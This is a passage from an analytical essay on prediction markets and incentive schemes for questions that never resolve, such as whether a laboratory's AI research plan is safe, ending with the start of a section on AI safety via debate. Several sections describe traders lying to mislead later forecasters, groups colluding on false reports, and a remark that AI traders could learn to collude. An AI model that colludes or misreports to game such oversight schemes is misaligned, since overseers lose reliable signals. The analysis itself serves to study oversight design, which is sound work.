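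*Rational Asset Pricing Bubbles* (Santos and Woodford, 1997) extends the case against bubbles to a much wider class of economies. Roughly, when all the economy's future income has a finite present value, an asset cannot carry a bubble if it has a final date or if people own more of it than others owe. The working-paper version (Santos and Woodford, 1995) also describes an exception that resembles a bet, in which one household owes another a fixed payment every year forever and the price of this debt includes a bubble. Borrowing limits would prevent someone from profiting by selling the debt short, investing enough to cover the payments, and spending the rest, because the market value of what they owed would eventually exceed any such limit.

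A short seller on a prediction exchange doesn't face that danger. She can always buy a YES and NO pair for $1 and deliver the YES share, so she never owes more than $1 per share. The same fact rules out the bubble. At 5 percent interest, a bubble of 10 cents would reach 99 cents after 47 years and $1.04 after 48. Traders can foresee this, so nobody would buy in year 47, or therefore in year 46, and so on back to the present.

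A bubble that might burst has to grow even faster while it lasts. With a 10 percent chance of bursting each year, it must grow by about 17 percent in every year it survives, so 10 cents becomes a dollar in 15 years. Diba and Grossman (1988), in *The Theory of Rational Bubbles in Stock Prices*, show that small bubbles can't keep bursting and being replaced, because no bubble can start after the first day of trading. A new bubble would have to come as a surprise, and surprises average zero. Since prices can't fall below zero, there are no negative bubbles to balance the positive ones.

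### A pair that never pays

These papers do not cover shares that traders can create and redeem in pairs. The calculations below are new and apply the same reasoning to such pairs. They assume that traders care only about expected winnings, share the same expectations, and can earn interest at rate r elsewhere.

Suppose that the claim never resolves and the exchange pays no interest. YES costs 60 cents, NO costs 40 cents, and savings earn 5 percent. To match a savings account, a YES holder needs an expected price of at least 63 cents next year, and a NO holder needs at least 42 cents. Those prices add up to $1.05, but a YES and a NO together will still be worth exactly $1, so at least one side must expect to do worse than a savings account. Traders on that side want to sell, nobody with the same expectations wants to buy, and the market empties as people assemble pairs and redeem them. Any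 price still displayed is left over from earlier trades.

Traders on both sides could keep their shares only if they expected different future prices. In this example, YES holders would have to expect a price of at least 63 cents next year, while NO holders would have to expect YES to fall to 58 cents or less. The two forecasts must differ by at least r dollars, whatever the current price.

An exchange can invest the dollar behind each pair of YES and NO shares and pay holders interest in proportion to the current price of their shares. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) describes this arrangement, which the two largest exchanges have adopted. At 5% a year, a YES share at 60 cents earns 3 cents and a NO share at 40 cents earns 2 cents. Both holders are therefore content if they expect next year's price to equal today's.

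A price that stays between 0 and 1 and has no expected change must converge. The swing trader from logical induction shows why. It earns at least 20 cents on every completed swing between 0.40 and 0.60, and can lose at most 40 cents on an unfinished one. If price changes average zero, so do the trader's profits, so it can complete at most two swings on average. Logical induction gave no limit this useful, but it also didn't assume, as this argument does, that traders' forecasts are right on average.

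The market is certain to converge, but its limit could be any price, and nothing connects that price to the claim. A constant price of 0.30 satisfies every trader in this market, and so does a constant price of 0.80. So does a price that starts at 0.50 and moves up or down on coin tosses, with each move half the size of the last.

The exchange could instead pay every share the same interest, whatever its price. At 5 percent, each pair earns 5 cents a year, so each share gets 2.5 cents. An asset that pays 2.5 cents a year forever is worth 50 cents, and since a bubble is impossible, the price must be exactly 0.50, whether the claim is "the plan is safe" or "the plan will end in disaster". If the exchange gave 70 percent of the interest to YES holders, the YES price would be 0.70. An accounting rule determines these prices, which are perfectly stable.

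### Adding a chance of resolution

Let h be the chance that the question resolves in a given year, and q the chance, on which all traders agree, that it resolves YES. The exchange pays no interest, and traders hold their shares until resolution. Next year, a YES share either resolves, with an average payout of q, or remains open and is worth what it is worth now. Its value V therefore satisfies

(1 + r) × V = h × q + (1 − h) × V

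which gives V = hq/(h + r). By the same reasoning, a NO share is worth h(1 − q)/(h + r).

If h and r are both 5 percent and q is 0.80, YES is worth 40 cents and NO is worth 10 cents. Buyers will bid up to 40 cents for YES. A seller who creates a pair for $1 and keeps the NO share needs at least 90 cents for the YES share. Between 40 and 90 cents, nobody who plans to hold to resolution wants to trade. The width of this band, in dollars, is r/(h + r).

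| Chance of resolution each year | Highest bid for YES | Lowest ask for YES | Width of band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| 50 percent | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| 5 percent | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 1 percent | 0.13 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All the rows use an interest rate of 5 percent and a shared belief of 80 percent.

An automated market maker like Hanson's doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the operator opens a market on the laboratory's research plan at 0.50, the question has a 5 percent chance of resolving each year, and every trader thinks the plan is 80 percent likely to be safe. YES and NO each cost 50 cents, but YES is worth only 40 cents and NO only 10, so nobody trades and the price stays where the operator set it. The price would also have stayed at 0.85 if the operator had started it there.

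On an exchange without a market maker, an interested party could choose the price. If the laboratory bids 89 cents for YES, a seller would be left with a NO share that cost her 11 cents and is worth 10 cents, so nobody accepts the bid except a speculator who expects to buy YES back for less. If nobody accepts, the market shows a bid of 89 cents and an ask of 90 cents, and the laboratory hasn't spent anything.

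A distant but fixed date has a similar effect. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) models a share's price as its chance of paying multiplied by a discount for the wait. At 5 percent a year, a dollar in ten years is worth 61 cents today. If a claim has an 80 percent chance of resolving YES in ten years, YES is worth 49 cents and NO 12 cents. These add up to 61 cents, but a YES and a NO together always sell for $1, so the formula can't set both prices at once. The 39-cent difference is the width of the band, which runs from 49 to 88 cents.

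Gebele and Matthes stress that traders want compensation for having no access to their money and for the risk that the platform fails, as well as for lost interest. The r in the band formula should include all three. If traders require 10 percent in total and the question has a 5 percent chance of resolving each year, the band runs from 0.27 to 0.93.

Disagreement among traders narrows the band. If the trader most confident in YES puts its chance at 90 percent and the least confident puts it at 50 percent, then with h and r at 5 percent the first will bid 45 cents for YES and the second 25 cents for NO, which shrinks the band to between 0.45 and 0.75. The band closes only when beliefs differ by at least r/h, which in this case means one trader is certain of YES and another certain of NO. At a resolution rate of 50 percent a year, a difference of 10 percentage points would be enough. Page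 and Clemen (2013) describe the same effect for individual traders. Those whose beliefs are near the market price stay out if they earn no interest on the money they commit. At a resolution rate of 50 percent and a price of 0.50, everyone who puts the chance between 45 and 55 percent would stay out.

### What interest can and can't repair

Paying interest makes more difference. If the exchange pays a rate i on the current value of each share and the price is steady, r − i replaces r in the formula. When i equals r, the band shrinks to a single point, the shared belief of 0.80, for any resolution rate above zero. If the resolution rate is zero, the price can again be anything.

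The jump is smaller in practice, because a low resolution rate gives traders little incentive to correct the price. Suppose the question has a 1 percent chance of resolving each year, and YES trades at 0.90 when everyone puts its probability at 0.80. A buyer overpays by 10 cents, but this matters only if the question resolves, so the expected loss is a tenth of a cent a year. Trading fees could easily exceed that, as could the expected gain from a small chance of reselling at 0.91.

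Maresca adds that exchanges pay roughly the same interest as a savings account, but some traders would otherwise buy stocks. If a trader expects 10 percent from stocks and the exchange pays 4 percent, r − i is still 6 percent. With h at 5 percent and q at 0.80, the band runs from 0.36 to 0.91, compared with 0.27 to 0.93 without interest.

Returning money early also helps. Gebele and Matthes describe how some Polymarket questions with several possible answers do this. If exactly one of three outcomes will happen, a trader who holds a NO share in each of two can convert the pair into a YES share in the third and $1 in cash. The total payoff is the same, but the trader gets the dollar immediately.

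Actual prices may drift much less than the band allows. Maresca tested this in simulated markets with ten traders, each played by the language model GPT-5.2. Every trader saw 200 random draws from an event whose true probability was either 5 or 95 percent, traded for ten rounds, and could put leftover cash into a safe or a risky investment. The event resolved in either four days or two years, and in the two-year version the safe investment returned 8 percent. For a 5 percent event, a band based on that return would run from about 0.05 to 0.12.

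The theory Maresca tested predicts a price of about 0.11, near the top of this range, because the same gain is a larger return on a cheaper share. A YES share that costs 20 cents and is worth 22 cents returns 10 percent, while a NO share that costs 80 cents and is worth 82 cents returns 2.5 percent, so traders favor the cheaper side and push the price towards 0.50. In the simulations, however, the longer wait added only 0.72 percentage points to the pricing error. Interest removed about 83 percent of this effect. It also raised the proportion of wealth that traders kept in the market from 17 to 62 percent, compared with 75 percent in the four-day version.

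This is encouraging for slow questions that have a definite date. It is weaker evidence about the research plan, because every trader in the simulation knew the event would resolve within two years and pay in full. The band in the simulation was 7 cents wide, but it would be 83 cents wide if the chance of resolution were 1 percent each year. Traders would then have far less reason to move the price to one edge.

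### Lower and upper prices in other theories

Finance has similar bands. A market is incomplete if traders can't assemble every pattern of payments from the assets on sale. For such a market, Santos and Woodford define an upper and a lower value for a stream of payments. The upper value is the smallest sum that buys a trading plan certain to pay at least as much as the stream. The lower value is the largest sum a trader could borrow against the stream and be certain to repay. Prices that offer no riskless profit can imply any value between the two.

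If the market contains nothing else that bears on the claim "the plan is safe", its upper value is $1 and its lower value is zero. Related claims can narrow the range. If YES shares in the 2030 audit, which every safe plan must pass, trade at 60 cents, and shares in a much stricter test, which only a safe plan could pass, trade at 15 cents, then "the plan is safe" should cost between 15 and 60 cents. These limits hold only if the exchange's rules recognise how the claims are related, for instance by letting someone who owes a safety share deliver an audit share instead.

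Santos and Woodford also give an example in which a price includes a bubble under one permitted way of valuing future payments but not under another. So in an incomplete market, there may be no fact about whether a price is too high.

The statistician Peter Walley built a theory of probability on bid and ask prices. A person's lower probability for a claim is the highest price at which they would buy a $1 bet on it, and their upper probability is the lowest price at which they would sell one. Ordinary probability requires the two to be equal, but Walley requires only that a person's bets never combine into a certain loss and that their prices are consistent with one another. Someone who knows nothing about a claim can give it a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1, instead of having to choose 0.50.

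Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk derive probability from a betting game. The upper price of a payoff is the smallest stake that lets a player, betting at the prices on offer, guarantee ending with at least that payoff. They can also prove convergence without assuming any true probabilities. Their argument is essentially the one Garrabrant and colleagues use for logical induction, and it leaves the limit equally undetermined.

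### Reading a wide band

A wide band can look like a failure to aggregate information, because the price may not reflect what traders believe. In the main example, every trader believes the plan is 80 percent likely to be safe, yet the market may display 0.50 or 0.89.

Someone who shares Walley's outlook might defend the band as a correct report of ignorance. On a question nobody can answer, a band from 0 to 1 avoids the false precision of a single price such as 0.65. Readers can also tell from the band that no trader is willing to stake money on either side.

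The formula counts against this defence, because the width r/(h + r) doesn't depend on the evidence. The band would be equally wide whether the traders' 80 percent came from ten thousand experiments or from a guess. The claim that Peano arithmetic is free of contradictions is an extreme case, since no finite search could confirm it. A share that pays only on confirmation is worth nothing to someone who must hold it, and a share that pays if someone finds a contradiction is worth almost nothing. The band therefore runs from 0 to nearly 1 on a claim that experts hardly doubt, because its width in such cases measures the cost of waiting.

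Ignorance is a better explanation when the band between bid and ask is wider than the wait for resolution can account for. Tirole gives the example of a seminar speaker who offers to bet that a proposition is correct. Only a listener with a counterexample would accept, so the speaker does better to withdraw the offer. Traders who fear that others know more will similarly bid less and ask more. If a question is due to resolve within a year and interest rates are 5 percent, the wait explains a band of about 5 cents. If the band is 40 cents, traders may suspect that somebody has inside knowledge, or too few people may be paying attention.

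An overseer can learn more from the two bids than from the last price. In the main example, the highest bids are 40 cents for YES and 10 cents for NO. Dividing the YES bid by the sum of the two gives 40/50, or 80 percent, which is exactly the probability the traders assign to YES. The sum, 50 cents, shows how heavily they discount the payout. If the overseer knew only that YES last traded at 65 cents, the traders' shared belief could be anything from 30 to 100 percent.

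If traders disagree, the ratio mixes the opinions of the two most extreme bidders. The bids of 45 and 25 cents in the earlier example give 64 percent, which neither trader believes. The ratio also becomes unreadable as resolution grows less likely. With a 0.1 percent chance each year, the bids would be 1.6 and 0.4 cents, and an exchange that quotes whole cents would show 1 and 0. If the question can never resolve, both bids are zero and the ratio is undefined.

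A laboratory that goes ahead with any plan priced above 0.70 could therefore be acting on an opening price, an interest rule or its own unaccepted bid. It could protect itself by requiring the highest bid to exceed 0.70, so that the whole band lies above the threshold. But at 5 percent interest, even if every trader put the chance of safety at 80 percent, the plan would pass this test only if the question had more than a 35 percent chance of resolving each year.

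## The view that payoffs can be manufactured

For questions that never resolve, several designers base traders' payoffs on later forecasts, other people's answers, submitted evidence or a few expensive investigations. This gives traders an incentive, but whether it leads them towards the truth depends on what they know and what they expect one another to do.

### Paying early traders on a later forecast

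*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market that pays its traders without observing an outcome. Traders arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, adds what she knows and announces her own probability. After each forecast, the market has a fixed probability α of ending. When it ends, the last forecast takes the place of the outcome.

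For a trader who moves the probability from *old* to *new*, the payment mixes what Hanson's formula gives for YES and for NO, weighted by the last forecast r:

payoff = b × [r × ln(*new*/*old*) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − *new*)/(1 − *old*))]

Suppose b = 10, the market on the laboratory's research plan stands at 0.50, and a trader raises it to 0.70. If the last forecast is 0.80, she earns 10 × [0.8 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.3/0.5)] = $1.67. An exchange can run the same market with shares. She buys 8.47 YES shares for $5.11, as she would in an ordinary market. Each share pays 80 cents at the end, so her profit is the same. If the last forecast is 0.50 instead, she loses 87 cents.

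A trader does best to report the probability she expects the last trader to give on average. If she is honest and later traders believe her, this equals her own probability, because the last trader will know everything she knows and more, and she can't predict which way the extra evidence will point. A trader whose probability is 0.70 therefore expects a profit of 82 cents, the same as in a market that resolves.

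Allen and colleagues found that private evidence fades from prices when traders must guess one another's guesses. That evidence is not lost here because later traders can use earlier traders' forecasts to work out what those traders knew.

### Misleading the last trader

A trader can also profit by lying if others believe her. The payment rewards certainty as well as agreement, so she earns more when she and the last trader both report 0.99 than when both report 0.49.

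Srinivasan and colleagues give an example with two traders in a market that opens at 0.50. The first will see either weak evidence against the claim, which makes its probability 0.49, or strong evidence for it, which makes its probability 0.99. The second trader's evidence is too weak to matter much. If the first trader sees the weak evidence and reports 0.49, the last forecast is also about 0.49, and with b = 10 she earns less than a cent. If she reports 0.99 instead, the second trader believes her, the last forecast is about 0.99, and she earns $6.37.

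Hiding a trader's report from the last trader wouldn't solve the problem. The earlier trader would then shift her forecast towards the market's starting point, because the last trader, who hasn't seen her evidence, is likely to be closer to it.

The remedy is to score each trader against someone who has also seen evidence from at least k later traders. The last k traders have too few people after them, so they get a flat fee. Srinivasan and colleagues prove a limit on how far a lie can shift the expected last forecast, which shrinks by a fixed percentage with each later trader. If every trader runs a separate test that is right 70 percent of the time, the limit falls by about 8 percent per trader and reaches one percentage point after 45 traders. With tests that are right 55 percent of the time, it takes 461 traders.

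Honesty can become the best choice much sooner, because a lie loses money when the last forecast moves back towards the truth. Under the paper's formula, the 70 percent tests need six later traders. To score 20 traders on average, the operator would set α to 1/26, which gives each trader about a 21 percent chance of receiving the flat fee.

The formula underestimates how many later traders are needed when the price is close to 0 or 1. Suppose the price is 0.99 and a trader's test favours the claim. If she pretends it went against the claim, the price falls to 0.977, and six later tests don't fully undo this. With b = 10, she expects to earn about a third of a cent more than by being honest. The gain is tiny, but with these tests no fixed number of later traders is enough to remove it at every price. A weaker guarantee in the same paper, which only keeps the gain from lying below a chosen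 amount, is safer to rely on.

### What the honest equilibrium assumes

The main theorem is that honest reporting is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium if there are enough later traders. This means a trader who expects everyone else to be honest can't gain by lying, whatever she has seen so far.

The theorem assumes that traders care only about expected winnings, reason perfectly and start from the same beliefs, and that they all know this about one another. Different evidence must lead to different forecasts, so that others can infer what a trader saw. Each trader's evidence must be informative but not conclusive. It must also be independent of the other traders' evidence given the truth, so their errors can't have a common cause.

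Srinivasan and colleagues point out that ordinary prediction markets need nearly the same assumptions for a comparable guarantee. However, when those assumptions fail, a self-resolving market suffers more damage because no outcome will correct the error. Suppose five traders all rely on one audit that is right 70 percent of the time, and each treats its favourable verdict as new evidence. They push the forecast from 0.50 to 0.986, when it should be 0.70. If later traders make the same mistake, the market pays all of them for it.

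There are also equilibria in which nobody reveals anything. If everyone expects the last forecast to be 0.90, each trader does best to report 0.90, whatever she knows. The first trader earns $3.68 for moving the market from 0.50, and the rest earn nothing. Srinivasan and colleagues argue that such an equilibrium is unattractive because traders earn more in an honest one.

That argument depends on evidence being free. If 20 traders each spend a dollar on a test, they spend $20, but with b = 10 the operator pays at most $6.93 in total for forecasts. Unless the operator raised b, the traders as a group would do better to skip the tests and repeat one another. Srinivasan and colleagues leave the cost of effort to future work.

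Scoring everyone against the same last forecast also closes a worse loophole. If the exchange instead scored each trader against the one six places later, so that it could pay people sooner, traders could alternate between forecasts of 0.10 and 0.90. Each would move the forecast a long way and exactly match the trader six places later, earning $17.58 at the operator's expense.

In another equilibrium, all the traders swap YES and NO, so that 0.30 means 0.70. Srinivasan and colleagues reasonably consider this too hard to coordinate, but a smaller change of meaning seems more likely. If all the traders take "the plan is safe" to mean "the plan passes its audits", they can be honest with one another and collect every payment without forecasting safety.

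Osipov and Osipov (2026), in *Collective Intelligence in Science*, consider experts whose evidence is too varied for others to infer from a number. They connect a self-resolving play-money market to a chat and show that the system can reach an equilibrium in which the experts share their private information directly. In the shared audit example, a chat could let traders discover that they were all counting the same evidence.

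### Paying people to predict one another

Older schemes, many of which Lehmann reviews, reward unverifiable answers without a market.

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction in 2005. It pays a person according to how well her answer predicts someone else's. In one version, if she answers x and a randomly chosen colleague answers y, she receives a fixed amount plus ln P(y | x), where P(y | x) is the probability of the colleague's answer given hers.

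For example, suppose half of all research plans are sound, and reviewers like 80 percent of sound plans and 30 percent of unsound ones. A reviewer who likes a plan should put the chance that a colleague likes it at 66 percent, and one who dislikes it should put it at 41 percent. If the fixed amount is $1 and her colleague is honest, a reviewer who likes the plan expects 36 cents for saying so and 23 cents for lying. But if the reviewers all agree to say they like every plan, each gets 59 cents.

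The operator needs to know these percentages to calculate the payments, and the reviewers must share the same starting beliefs. Lehmann doubts this holds in most real applications.

Collusion has also occurred in practice. Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which online workers played a simple peer prediction game many times. They soon coordinated on false reports that paid more, while workers on a flat fee were more truthful. The design put peer prediction at a disadvantage, since repetition made collusion easy and honesty took no effort. But AI traders that meet on thousands of questions would have at least as much opportunity to learn to collude.

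The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, doesn't require the operator to know people's starting beliefs. Each person gives her own answer and predicts how others will answer. An answer scores ln(x/y), where x is the share of people who gave it and y is the geometric mean of the shares people predicted. A second score rewards accurate predictions. If 40 percent of people call a plan unsafe and the mean prediction was 25 percent, "unsafe" scores ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47. If the other 60 percent call it safe and the mean prediction was 75 percent, "safe" scores ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22.

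The method assumes that people treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think, so someone who considers the plan unsafe should expect that answer to be more common than the rest of the group predicts. It also requires a large group with the same starting beliefs, and like peer prediction, it has dishonest equilibria that pay at least as well as honest answers.

Most experiments on the truth serum have told participants that honesty will earn them the most, without explaining the scoring rule. Lehmann finds that this assurance reliably makes answers more accurate, but it would work just as well if nobody ever calculated the scores. In one experiment, participants saw their scores but were given no such assurance, and their answers still improved as the survey went on. An assurance would probably have less effect on programs that can calculate their own payoffs.

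Bayesian markets, proposed by the economist Aurélien Baillon, apply the same reasoning to trading. People answer a yes-or-no question and can then trade an asset that pays one cent for each percent of people who answered yes. Those who said yes may only buy, and those who said no may only sell. Suppose people whose true answer is yes expect 60 percent to answer yes, and people whose true answer is no expect 45 percent to. At a price of 50 cents, both groups expect to gain by answering honestly. Someone who falsely answers no could only sell for 50 cents an asset she believes is worth 60. As with the truth serum, people must start from the same beliefs and treat their own answer as evidence about others' answers.

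Reciprocal scoring divides forecasters into groups and pays them by how close their group's median forecast is to another group's. It assumes that forecasters see the other group's median as a good guide to the truth, and that the groups don't collude. Karger and colleagues tested a version of it in 2021 with 1,284 online participants and ten forecasting tasks. Participants paid by reciprocal scoring were significantly more accurate than those with no incentive. They were slightly less accurate than those paid on the true outcome, but that difference could have been due to chance.

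However, these participants had to match a team of "superforecasters", forecasters with proven records. As Lehmann points out, they may have assumed that the team would be close to the truth, which is a stronger reason for honesty than having to match people like themselves. In a second study, two teams of experienced forecasters estimated how policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. Their median estimates were fairly similar, but nobody could check whether the estimates were right. An overseer assessing a research plan would also be unable to check the estimates, and would lack forecasters with a record on such questions.

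### Settling a question from submitted evidence

All these schemes pay people according to what other people say. The evidence markets of Hossain and colleagues instead settle a question using evidence that the traders submit. In their example of comparing AI models, each piece of evidence is a test question with its answer. The market closes once it has K questions. The exchange calculates the fraction θ of the questions that each model answered correctly, then draws the winner at random, giving each model a chance proportional to e^(θ/τ), where τ is a temperature chosen by the operator.

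Suppose model A answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and model B answers 60. A has an 88 percent chance of winning the draw at a temperature of 0.1, but only a 55 percent chance at a temperature of 1.

The random draw discourages traders from hiding evidence. If the model with the higher score always won, a trader with money on A could swing a close contest by withholding a few questions that favour B. With the draw, each question changes the odds only slightly. Hossain and colleagues prove that a trader with M of the K pieces of evidence can change the outcomes' probabilities by at most M/(τK) in total by withholding some, where τ is the temperature. For a trader with 5 of the 100 questions, that is at most 2.5 percentage points for each model when τ is 1, and 25 points when τ is 0.1.

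Traders also earn money for their evidence. As the evidence improves, the exchange lowers b in Hanson's formula, which shrinks the penalty for having given the winner a low probability. A trader whose evidence lowers b from 10 to 9 while the price stays at 0.50 earns 69 cents whoever wins. The same change in b at a price of 0.95 would earn her 20 cents on average, so traders earn the most for evidence when the market is most uncertain.

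The main theorem combines these results to show that, for any small amount ε, the operator can set the temperature high enough that a trader never gains more than ε by giving a false probability or submitting only part of her evidence, whatever she expects others to do. This guarantee is stronger than the equilibrium of the self-resolving market, where honesty pays only if others are honest.

A high temperature can make the draw almost meaningless, though. If b = 10 and a trader has 5 of the 100 questions, the formula requires a temperature of about 21 to guarantee that she can't gain more than 10 cents. A would then win only 51 percent of the time, even if it got every question right and B got none right. The formula describes a worst case, so a much lower temperature may be safe in practice. Hossain and colleagues also suggest ignoring the draw and reading the scores directly. The market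 would then serve mainly to collect evidence, and its price would matter much less.

The theorem covers withheld evidence but not false evidence. Somebody has to reject questions that are irrelevant, wrong or copied from earlier ones. Hossain and colleagues give this job to a language model. They rule out peer prediction because the people checking the evidence may have bets on the result. Anyone who disagrees with the model's decision can stake money on a challenge, and the model decides again after reading the objection. The challenger loses the stake if the decision stands.

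They acknowledge that this judge is a central point of failure, and expect better models to make fewer mistakes. But the same model also decides appeals, so an appeal may not correct an error caused by a blind spot. The collection could also be lopsided, because it contains whatever questions the traders happened to have.

The judge's task is harder for the research plan than for a test question, whose answer is often easy to check. For the plan, the judge must decide whether a clean inspection of an AI system's logs supports the claim that the plan is safe in the long run, which is much of what the overseer wanted to know in the first place.

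### Auditing a few questions at random

If questions are expensive to answer, an operator could investigate a random fraction a of them and multiply the stakes by 1/a. If an audit costs $50,000, auditing 1,000 questions costs $50 million, but auditing 5 percent of them costs $2.5 million. As Lehmann explains, a forecaster who cares only about expected winnings still does best by reporting honestly, because the chance of an audit scales the expected payoff of every report equally.

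The trader who moved the research plan from 0.50 to 0.70 would gain $3.36 or lose $5.11 in an ordinary market. With a 5 percent chance of an audit, the stakes are 20 times as large. She gains $67.29 if an audit finds for YES, loses $102.17 if it finds for NO, and gets her money back if there is no audit. Her expected profit is

0.05 × (0.70 × $67.29 − 0.30 × $102.17) = $0.82

which is the same as before.

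She now has to put up $102.17 instead of $5.11. At 5 percent interest, tying up that money for a year costs her $5.11, about six times her expected profit. She comes out ahead only if the exchange pays interest or takes no more than about two months to choose which questions to audit. Traders who can't afford to lose $102 will bet less or stay out. The operator's largest possible loss on a question also rises, from $6.93 to $138.63, although the expected loss is no higher.

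An audit helps only if it could answer the question. No auditor, at any price, can find out today whether a research plan is safe in the long run. The laboratory could pay for an expert opinion, but traders would then be betting on what the expert will say. Mixing such questions with easier ones doesn't help if traders can tell them apart. If 400 of the 1,000 questions can't be audited, traders have no reason to work on those 400, and the gap between bid and ask prices stays as wide as it would be without audits.

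### Experiments with markets paid on their own price

*Second-Generation Prediction Markets for Information Aggregation* (Slamka, Jank and Skiera, 2012) distinguishes markets that pay on an outcome from a newer kind that determines payoffs in other ways. Companies can use the newer kind to find out which product ideas people prefer, a question that no event settles. The study compared three of these alternative payment rules with payment on the outcome. Forecasts under the alternative rules were almost as accurate, and prices and trading volumes were similar except in the last hours before the close. That exception is unsurprising because traders who will soon be paid the closing price have the most reason to push it then.

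Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, compared two kinds of market in a small laboratory experiment. Six people traded over ten rounds on the proportion of black balls in an urn. In each round, three randomly chosen participants traded in a market that paid according to the true proportion, and the other three traded in one that paid according to its own closing price. Both groups saw the same five random draws from the urn. The markets closed without warning one to two minutes after the last draw, so nobody could safely wait to set the final price.

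The average squared error of the closing prices was 0.012 in the self-resolving markets and 0.033 in the ordinary ones, equivalent to typical errors of 11 and 18 percentage points. Most of the difference comes from one round in which the urn held 28 percent black balls. The self-resolving market closed at 24 percent in that round, and the ordinary one closed at 72. Without that round, the averages are 0.013 and 0.014.

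Ten pairs of markets are too few for a statistical test, as the experimenters stress. Only four of the six participants could clearly explain how the two payment rules differed. The instructions also described the closing price as the market's judgment in light of the draws, which may have encouraged people to use the draws.

A follow-up, *Self-resolving information markets* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2020), found that prices in matched pairs of markets moved together significantly more than prices in randomly paired markets. Ahlstrom-Vij describes the average accuracy of the two kinds of market as "practically equivalent".

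These results make it hard to argue that prices must stop tracking the facts when a market pays traders according to its own price. But traders in the urn experiment steadily received clear evidence, and nobody had a reason to want a wrong answer. Traders in a market on the research plan would have much less such evidence, and the laboratory would have a strong interest in the result.

### Whether anything anchors the price

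Critics can object that a self-resolving market is a bubble, because its shares have no value apart from what traders think of them. If everyone expects the market to close at a given price, whether 0.90 or 0.20, then that is the right price. The exchange does pay out at the close, so this isn't a rational bubble in the strict sense, but nothing outside the market fixes the payment. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams compare the problem to Keynes's beauty contest. An informed trader in an ordinary market knows that the outcome will eventually prove her right, but in a self-resolving market she may have to follow a misinformed crowd.

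Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams reply that traders need something to coordinate on, and the question itself is the only thing they can all be expected to notice, so a convention of taking it at face value should arise. One participant made much the same point unprompted, saying it wasn't clear what else anyone could do except use the draws and assume that others were doing so too. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams also point to stock markets, where investors respond to a company's performance although no final event reveals what a share is worth. That comparison is weaker for a claim that never resolves, because companies can pay dividends.

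The face-value argument works well for an urn, but traders in a market on the research plan would also notice the opening price, the laboratory's announcements and the best-known audit, and they could coordinate on any of these instead. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams suspect that even slight signs of manipulation might break the convention, and propose testing this.

Srinivasan and colleagues answer the objection differently. In their market, the last trader has seen everyone else's forecasts, so her forecast should be closer to the truth than an earlier one. Traders who repeat the current forecast earn nothing in the uninformative equilibrium.

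Peter McCluskey's blog post *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets* (Bayesian Investor, 2024) assesses this design. McCluskey had criticised an earlier proposal to pay traders on the market price, because a manipulator could push the price anywhere and nobody would have a reliable reward for pushing it back. Ending the market at a random moment is an important improvement. If M of the N traders are manipulators, the chance that one of them makes the last forecast is M/N, or 10 percent with 10 manipulators among 100 traders. This protection depends on the exchange preventing one person from trading under many names. Srinivasan and colleagues also suggest averaging several late forecasts to reduce the effect of a single dishonest one.

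McCluskey finds it reasonable to assume that traders will be honest if there is some chance, possibly a very small one, that the truth will settle the market, but less reasonable if the last forecast is certain to settle it. An example shows why a small chance could matter. Suppose traders agree that a claim has a 30 percent chance of being true, but each expects the others to report 0.90. The exchange pays according to an audit 5 percent of the time and otherwise according to a later trader's forecast, and it pays that trader in the same way. The best report is then 0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.87. If later traders reason likewise and report 0.87, the best report falls to 0.84, and repeating this reasoning lowers it toward 0.30. In theory, even rare audits therefore remove the uninformative equilibrium. But getting within 0.01 of 0.30 takes 80 rounds of this reasoning, and traders must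 expect one another to complete them.

According to McCluskey, self-resolving markets are most useful when later traders will be better informed, even if nobody ever learns the answer for certain. The post's example is whether a social media site in spring 2020 should have suppressed claims that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. People who considered the question in 2024 had better evidence, so paying traders in 2020 for predicting those later judgments would have been useful. McCluskey expects these markets to be pointless for questions nobody expects to learn more about, such as how many angels fit on the head of a pin.

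The post also considers a market on whether AI will destroy humanity. If the danger becomes visible only when it is too late to act, no better-informed trader will arrive in time to reward an early warning, so the market would be biased against such scenarios. McCluskey thinks it more likely that weak evidence will keep accumulating, for instance about how fast AI is improving and how far the leading system is ahead of its rivals. Traders could then be paid for anticipating that evidence, and McCluskey would rather have good incentives in some scenarios than in none.

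## Debate and market making, where a judge supplies the verdict

A self-resolving market pays its traders according to one another's reports. In debate and market making, a judge instead reads arguments from AI models and gives a verdict that determines the models' rewards. These methods replace a question that may never resolve, such as whether the laboratory's research plan is safe, with the question of what a particular judge concludes after reading the arguments, which resolves the same afternoon. Nobody has to hold a share for decades or find a buyer for it. The difficulty is that the judge may reach the wrong conclusion.

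### A game that always ends

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training AI models through zero-sum debate. Two models each state an answer and then take turns making short statements, and a judge picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. Because the number of turns is fixed, every debate ends with a verdict, so convergence is guaranteed and the only open question is whether the verdict is correct.

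"AI safety via debate" rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Suppose two debaters are asked where a judge should go on holiday, and Alice says Alaska while Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has no answer. The judge sees only the line of argument that two strong opponents thought decisive, not a full comparison of Alaska and Bali. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because she has conceded that Alaska was not the best answer.

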